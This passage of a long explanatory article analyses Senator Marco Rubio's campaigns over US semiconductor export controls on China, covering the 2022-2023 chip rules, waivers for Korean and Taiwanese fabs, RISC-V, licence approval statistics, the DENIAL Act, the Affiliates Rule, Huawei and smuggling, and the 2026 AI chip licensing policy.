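In July 2023, while officials were preparing the update, the chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm went to Washington to argue against it. Rubio accused them of "putting profits ahead of national security" and urged the administration and Congress to resist their "last-minute lobbying", National Review reported. "We cannot allow China to get its hands on advanced AI chips," he said.

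The companies had money at stake. Nvidia had said the limits on high-end chips could affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter, and Intel had also released a reduced-capability AI processor after the first rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's case that month went beyond sales. It asked the administration to hold off on the restrictions until it had consulted industry and outside experts about whether they were narrow, clear, consistently applied and coordinated with allies.

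Rubio's statement addressed the motive but not the request for an assessment. BIS did not entirely dismiss that request. In the October rule, it agreed that consultation reduces unintended consequences and said it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the new chip limits, but it still tightened the limits.

### Waivers for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

The October 2022 rule applied to factories in China regardless of who owned them, so it also covered plants belonging to South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC. According to Rhodium Group, the controls on US persons suddenly forced all three to rush to seek licences. BIS gave them one-year waivers.

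In his May letter, Rubio objected that Samsung had lobbied for an exemption that allowed "business as usual" in China. He asked Raimondo whether BIS was delaying the final rule to accommodate the Koreans. He also asked how far Samsung and SK Hynix had got in winding down their Chinese operations, treating their one-year waivers as time to leave. When the Wall Street Journal reported in June that BIS would extend the waivers for the foreseeable future, Rubio and Hawley wrote that talk of a grace period had been "spin" and urged Raimondo to reject any extension.

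The administration had several reasons to keep the factories running. Samsung made roughly 40 percent of its NAND memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. Such plants need a steady flow of parts and new tools, and cutting it off would have disrupted the world's memory supply and the business of two of South Korea's most important companies. The controls also depended on the cooperation of allied governments, which *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration fully recognised. The main doubt was whether the companies could keep restricted technology away from Chinese chipmakers, and they spent months negotiating with US officials about it.

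Rubio and Hawley did not believe they could. They cited the recent arrest in South Korea of a former Samsung executive, whom prosecutors accused of stealing blueprints to copy a Samsung factory in China. The case showed that Samsung's methods might be a target for theft, but the senators did not connect the alleged theft to anything shipped under a waiver. Ending the waivers would not have protected blueprints held in South Korea.

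They also argued that the waivers punished American, Dutch and Japanese companies that had complied with the controls, because Korean and Taiwanese firms would take their market share. This argument is plausible for Micron, an American memory maker that competes directly with Samsung and SK Hynix. It is less convincing for makers of chipmaking tools, because the waivers let them keep selling to the Korean firms' plants in China.

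Rubio lost this argument in the short term. In October 2023, BIS made Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations "validated end users", a status with no expiry date that let suppliers ship them approved equipment without individual licences. TSMC's plant in Nanjing received the same status in 2024. The October rules also included a separate temporary licence, due to expire at the end of 2025, which Rhodium Group had interpreted as a deadline for the three companies to diversify out of China. But the new status gave them little reason to hurry.

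The policy changed after Rubio left the Senate. In August 2025, BIS announced it would revoke the Korean companies' status at the end of the year, and TSMC soon learned it would lose its status too. BIS said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to operate, but not expansion or technological upgrades. It then approved annual licences for 2026. The factories stayed open, contrary to what Rubio and Hawley had wanted, but their owners again needed permission each year.

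### Older chips and the missing final rule

In the June letter, Rubio and Hawley also complained that the rule imposed "no limits on legacy chips", the older kinds found in cars, appliances and industrial machinery. They pointed out that these chips make up most of the world's chip sales and could also support the Chinese military. In May, Rubio had given the example of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that was going ahead with a major expansion after confirming that it could buy American equipment for less sophisticated products.

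Rubio presented this as a way around the rule, but the rule's DRAM threshold left older production unrestricted, as BIS intended. He disagreed with the design itself, which the 2023 update barely changed in his favour. BIS kept the 16/14-nanometre threshold and said it wanted to avoid restricting the servicing of equipment at older plants.

BIS did restrict some older machinery. A chipmaker can use a DUV lithography machine to print finer circuits than it was built for by splitting a pattern into several parts and exposing the wafer once for each. The exposures must line up, so BIS based its limit on how accurately the machine positions the wafer. Rhodium Group calculated that the new limit covered ASML's NXT:1970Ci, a machine two generations older than the Dutch government's cutoff model. But BIS was concerned with the advanced chips these machines could make, not older chips.

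Rhodium Group noted that critics of the threshold objected for the opposite reason from Rubio. They argued that BIS could not enforce it, because widely used DUV machines can make such advanced chips. This gap matters less for AI chips than for phone chips. In Rhodium Group's illustration, 20 random defects leave 97 percent of the chips working on a wafer of 600 phone processors, but only 70 percent on a wafer of 66 chips the size of an A100. China could therefore make large AI chips on older machines, but each working chip would cost much more.

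Rubio's remaining complaint was that BIS was moving too slowly. He wrote in May that it had still not issued a final version of the rule, seven months after the rule appeared. The only change so far had come in January, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added Macau, a Chinese territory since 1999. Rubio said this corrected "an embarrassing oversight".

The complaint was weaker than it sounds, because the controls were already in force without a final rule. BIS had issued them as an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect while the agency collects comments. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. But the wait for a final rule did delay fixes to mistakes in the controls. Nvidia had been selling the A800 for about a year before the new limits took effect on 17 November 2023, and the chip was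 a top seller in China, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023).

BIS issued the new chip and equipment rules as interim rules in October 2023 and extended the comment period in December, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Rubio had again not gotten the final rule he wanted. Officials expected to revise the controls every year, which was probably more useful than a final text because companies can redesign the technology within months.

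### RISC-V

Rubio's next proposal concerned RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use free of charge. An instruction set specifies the basic commands through which software controls a processor, and every processor follows one. Chip designers usually license theirs from Intel or the British company Arm. A company that adopts RISC-V must still design its own processor and find a factory to make it.

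In October 2023, Rubio and Warner were among the lawmakers pressing the administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. On 2 November, Rubio and members of a House committee on China wrote to Raimondo, asking her to require a licence for any US person working with China on RISC-V (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Gallagher, Rubio, Select Committee Members Urge Sec. Raimondo*, 2023).

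The lawmakers feared that China would use RISC-V to end its dependence on Western chip designs, which gave Washington much of its leverage. They cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. They also noted that a new Chinese working committee on the standard included Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, both of which were on the Entity List.

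The Chinese military had also shown some interest in RISC-V. A research academy of the People's Liberation Army had published a patent that September for a chip using it, as Inquirer's *China bets on open-source chips as US export controls mount* (2024) reported. But the traceable sums were small. iTnews Asia's *China bets on open-source RISC-V standard for chip design* cites a Reuters review that found at least $50 million of Chinese state investment in RISC-V projects between 2018 and 2023.

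CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called regulation of RISC-V "legally tenuous and potentially counterproductive". The body that manages the standard moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, partly to protect itself from this kind of dispute, so BIS cannot stop it from publishing the standard or admitting Chinese members. BIS can only restrict Americans' participation, for which the lawmakers wanted a licence requirement. But much of the work in this field is public, and two weeks before the lawmakers wrote, BIS had confirmed in its October rule that the existing restrictions on US persons in chipmaking did not cover published information or fundamental research.

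They could reply that they were worried about the expertise Americans share with Chinese colleagues beyond the published text. That is a better target for controls, but restricting it could still backfire. Chinese engineers would probably continue without the Americans, who would lose their influence over the standard. CSET points to 2019, when restrictions on Huawei drove American companies out of telecoms standards bodies and BIS had to write an exception to let them back in. Start-ups might also move abroad to avoid the rules.

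The timing was also questionable, because RISC-V did little to help China replace the chips BIS controlled in 2023. Those were specialised AI processors, which typically use their makers' own instruction sets. CSET accepted that this could change, because BIS did not plan to relax its performance limits and ordinary processors would eventually improve enough to exceed them. A free instruction set would then help China design substitutes. The lawmakers were trying to address that problem early, and in April 2024 Commerce told them it was reviewing the risks.

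## Licences, loopholes and enforcement

Rubio also argued that BIS approved far too many licence applications. Rubio and Hawley (2023) wrote in their June letter that the bureau had approved 94 percent of applications for exports to China in 2020 and 88 percent in 2021, which they blamed on the Biden administration's "broken export-control regime". A year earlier, Rubio and McCaul (2022) had complained that BIS was denying less than 1 percent of applications to supply SMIC.

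### What the approval rates measure

The first two percentages come from The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022). The 94 percent represents 2,652 approved applications. The higher figure is for 2020, when the Trump administration was issuing the licences. The Journal also warned that changes in how the data were compiled made the two years hard to compare. One likely reason is that, according to CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2*, BIS began adding Hong Kong's licences to China's total at about that time.

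Both percentages exclude applications that BIS returned without action. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1* included them for 2018 to 2022, which lowered the average approval rate by 20 percentage points to 73 percent. The law firm Foley Hoag suggests in *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* that an exporter that senses opposition may ask for its application back, so some returned applications may be ones that BIS would have refused.

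The SMIC figure comes from data that BIS gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS received 206 applications involving SMIC, approved 188, returned 17 and denied one. One denial in 206 is 0.5 percent, so Rubio and McCaul's figure was correct, but it covers less than six months and begins before SMIC's listing in December 2020. BIS objected to drawing conclusions from "an arbitrary snapshot in time". The approved licences were worth $41.9 billion, which still supports Rubio's complaint that the terms of the listing stopped very little.

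Even a complete approval rate is a poor measure of how strict BIS is, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. If BIS approves 80 applications for pumps and refuses 20 for AI chips, the approval rate is 80 percent. Once exporters learn that BIS will refuse the chip applications, they stop filing them, and the rate rises to 100 percent even though BIS is as strict as before. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, wrote in *The Rant Continues* that this was why the rate had stayed near 90 percent for at least 30 years. The State Department denied only 0.7 percent of applications to export arms in fiscal 2021, according to CSET.

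The approval rate also leaves out trade that needs no licence. About $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 involved dual-use technologies on the Commerce Control List, and $22.1 billion of that went without a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). This is better evidence for Rubio's position than the approval rate, but it reflects the rules on which sales need licences rather than the decisions of licensing officials, who see only the sales that require an application.

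### Commerce's defence

Commerce responded with its own statistics. On 30 May 2023, Shepardson (2023), in *US closely scrutinizing export requests to China*, reported Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler's testimony that the government had denied or returned about 26 percent of 5,064 applications in 2022. Rubio and Hawley were still using the older figures a month later. In separate testimony reported by Shepardson, BIS head Alan Estevez gave an approval rate of 69.9 percent for the 2022 budget year. He said that approvals for China "are not loopholes in our controls" and that China applications took an average of 77 days, compared with about 40 for all destinations.

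In July 2024, BIS published licensing figures for Chinese companies on the Entity List. It had approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications between 2018 and 2023, or 67 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). The approved licences were worth about $335 billion, and those it denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion. The dollar figures are exporters' estimates, and companies often don't use a licence in full.

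The bureau said many approvals followed policies set for Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020, and some Huawei licences covered office furniture and exercise equipment. This is a fair answer to the claim that every approval was a security failure. It is less persuasive on SMIC, because the Biden administration could have changed the policy it inherited but left it largely alone until December 2024.

### The DENIAL Act

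On 22 June 2023, Rubio and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, introduced a bill to make refusal the default. In a statement published in the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Rubio Introduce Bill to Protect American Intellectual Property*, Rubio called the existing system a "rubber-stamp approval process". The text of the U.S. Senate's *DENIAL Act of 2023* (2023) says that the Secretary of Commerce "shall deny" a licence to send technology to any Chinese or Russian end user. The Secretary could approve one only by going through these steps:

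1. The Secretary sends six congressional committees a report on the buyer, the technology, its value and its intended use. The report must explain how the sale advances American national security and why it would not advance China's or Russia's.
2. The Secretary waits 30 days after the committees receive the report. A "pressing national security imperative", justified in detail, allows immediate approval.
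3. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the licence within the 30 days, the Secretary cannot approve it. Otherwise the Secretary may go ahead.

Commerce could issue the licence if Congress did nothing. To block it, both chambers would have to pass a resolution, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override a veto, all within 30 days. Some summaries got this step wrong. The law firm Kelley Drye, for example, told clients in *Senate Bill Proposes to Curb Export Licenses* that BIS would have to obtain Congress's approval for each licence. The bill provided for faster votes, but blocking a licence would still be very hard, because a president whose own Commerce Department wanted to grant it would probably veto the resolution.

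The reports would probably have mattered more. If BIS denied or returned 26 percent of 5,064 applications in 2022, about 3,700 remained. Under a broad reading of the bill, each approval would have needed a report arguing that it helped national security, which would be hard to show for goods such as office furniture. BIS would have had to stop a good deal of harmless trade or write thousands of reports that few members of Congress would read.

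It is not clear that the DENIAL Act covered chips, because it referred only to technology. The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which uses "item" to mean a commodity, software or technology. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The design files for an Nvidia A100 are therefore technology, while the finished chip is a commodity. Read literally, the bill would have restricted a licence to send the design files to China but not one to send the chip.

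Rubio plainly meant it to cover both, since he later recommended the bill as a way to stop exports of advanced semiconductors. The word "includes" leaves some room for his reading, but an exporter would have had a good argument against it. The sponsors could have avoided the problem by writing "item" instead.

The bill would also have affected Chinese engineers working in the United States. It covered every Chinese and Russian citizen, and the 2018 law counts releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export. That law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, but it generally does count people on temporary visas. In 2020, BIS decided 482 applications to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals and denied three, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the bill, such applications would have been refused unless Commerce made a case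 to Congress for each one.

### Companies owned by listed companies

The DENIAL Act would also have extended Entity List restrictions to any company that listed companies controlled, or in which they together owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The restrictions generally apply only to the companies named on the list, so an American supplier may be able to sell to a listed company's subsidiary without a licence.

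Suppose a listed company owns all of a holding company, which owns 30 percent of a chip designer. A second listed company owns 25 percent of the designer directly. Their stakes add up to 55 percent, so the designer faces the same restrictions as a listed company. If the second company sells 6 percentage points to an unlisted investor, the total falls to 49 percent and the ownership test no longer covers the designer, though the restrictions still apply if the listed companies control it.

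The bill never left the Senate Banking Committee and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. On 29 September that year, BIS used its existing powers to issue a similar 50 percent rule, the Affiliates Rule. It also covered companies owned by parties on the Military End User List and some Treasury sanctions lists, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). An affiliate faced the strictest restrictions that applied to any of its listed owners.

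The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025, initially for a year, as part of a trade deal with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. During the suspension, BIS again treats a subsidiary as legally distinct from its listed parent, according to the National Law Review.

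### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G-like capabilities and a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. On 14 September, Rubio (2023) wrote to Raimondo that this proved the "woeful inadequacy" of the small-yard approach. He made three demands:

- Commerce should revoke every existing licence to supply Huawei.
- It should apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, as he had asked since 2020.
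- It should put Huawei's other main Chinese suppliers on the Entity List and deny licences to sell to them.

Rubio conceded that the phone might not be a real breakthrough, since Huawei and SMIC might have used older, uneconomical processes or relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign chips. The right response depends on the explanation. Tighter controls on machines would help limit SMIC's production, but smuggling requires enforcement, and new rules come too late for chips already stockpiled. Rubio nevertheless said it was "clear" that the controls had failed.

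His first demand had little to do with the phone's main processor. Rubio complained that Commerce had let Qualcomm and Intel sell Huawei less advanced chips, but those sales do not explain how SMIC made a 7-nanometre one. He also wrote that Huawei's phone sales fell from 240 million in 2020 to 60 million the next year under sanctions, which suggests that the controls did considerable damage even with some licences in place. His second demand fitted the evidence better, because SMIC depended on foreign chipmaking equipment.

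In April 2024, Huawei's new MateBook X Pro laptop turned out to contain an advanced Intel processor. Rubio and Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican in the House, responded by again asking Commerce to revoke all of Huawei's licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Revoking Huawei’s Export Licenses*. By July, BIS had revoked eight Huawei-related ones since the start of the year, without naming the companies that held them. This was a partial success for Rubio, though other lawmakers were also pressing BIS.

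### Brite Semiconductor

Brite Semiconductor designs chips in Shanghai. In December 2023, Reuters reported that it was part-owned by SMIC, offered design services to at least six Chinese military suppliers and could still buy American chip-design software. Rubio wrote to Raimondo the following week and asked her to put Brite under the same licensing requirements as SMIC, according to Reuters' *US Senator Marco Rubio calls on Biden to sanction Chinese chip firm*. He also wanted tighter controls on sales of design software to China.

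Reuters found no evidence that Brite or its American suppliers had broken export rules. Rubio saw this as a flaw in the rules, since SMIC's listing did not extend to a company it partly owned. The 50 percent rule would have covered Brite only if SMIC and other listed companies held at least half of it or controlled it. Rubio's request to apply SMIC's terms to Brite was milder than it sounded, because those terms, which he had called "utterly ineffective" in 2020, still left most sales to case-by-case review. Brite's suppliers would have had to seek licences, but BIS could have granted many of them.

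The Commerce Department replied on 8 March 2024 that it would keep Rubio's concerns about Brite "in mind" when considering additions to the Entity List, according to Reuters' *US to consider concerns about China's Brite in trade sanction decisions*. Rubio welcomed the reply but called the words "meaningless" without swift action. Soon afterwards, Brite's shares rose 171 percent on their first day of trading in Shanghai.

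### Smuggled Nvidia chips

On 3 September 2024, Rubio (2024) wrote to Raimondo about chips reaching China in breach of the controls. He cited a July Wall Street Journal report on 70 Chinese entities that, by his account, imported thousands of advanced Nvidia chips a year and passed them to organisations tied to the People's Liberation Army. He also cited an August New York Times report about an open chip market in Shenzhen. In his summary, procurement documents suggested that more than a dozen entities affiliated with China, some with military connections, had bought restricted chips.

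Rubio urged Raimondo to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of critical technology to any entity in China, without waiting for the DENIAL Act. But BIS had already adopted one in October 2022 for most applications to export advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers do not apply for licences. A wider presumption would have restricted more lawful trade without closing the market for smuggled chips in Shenzhen.

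To stop smuggling, BIS needs people who can trace shipments and check buyers, particularly in the countries the chips pass through. It had few of them, and Rubio and McCaul had pointed out in 2022 that only nine export control officers were posted abroad. But in the 2024 letter, Rubio blamed officials' "lethargic posture" on a belief that all trade was good for America. He quoted Raimondo's admission that she had "no illusions that we are doing it perfectly". Reinsch had argued that controlling everything makes enforcement impossible, and a large increase in licence applications could have left BIS with even less time to pursue smugglers.

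### AI chip licences in 2026

US policy on AI chips has moved away from the blanket presumption that Rubio wanted. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed licence applications for these and less powerful chips case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Rubio was by then Secretary of State, and his department was among those advising BIS on licence applications.

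The new policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 at which the October 2023 rule required a licence. Exporters must show that the sale will not reduce supplies for American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

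By May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

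Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that a limited number reached China by August under import licences from Beijing. Nvidia has reportedly since stopped shipping them.

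BIS has meanwhile tightened the rules outside China. Its November 2026 rule on remote access by Chinese companies applies above a combined processing score of 12 million, roughly that of 2,400 A100s. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.
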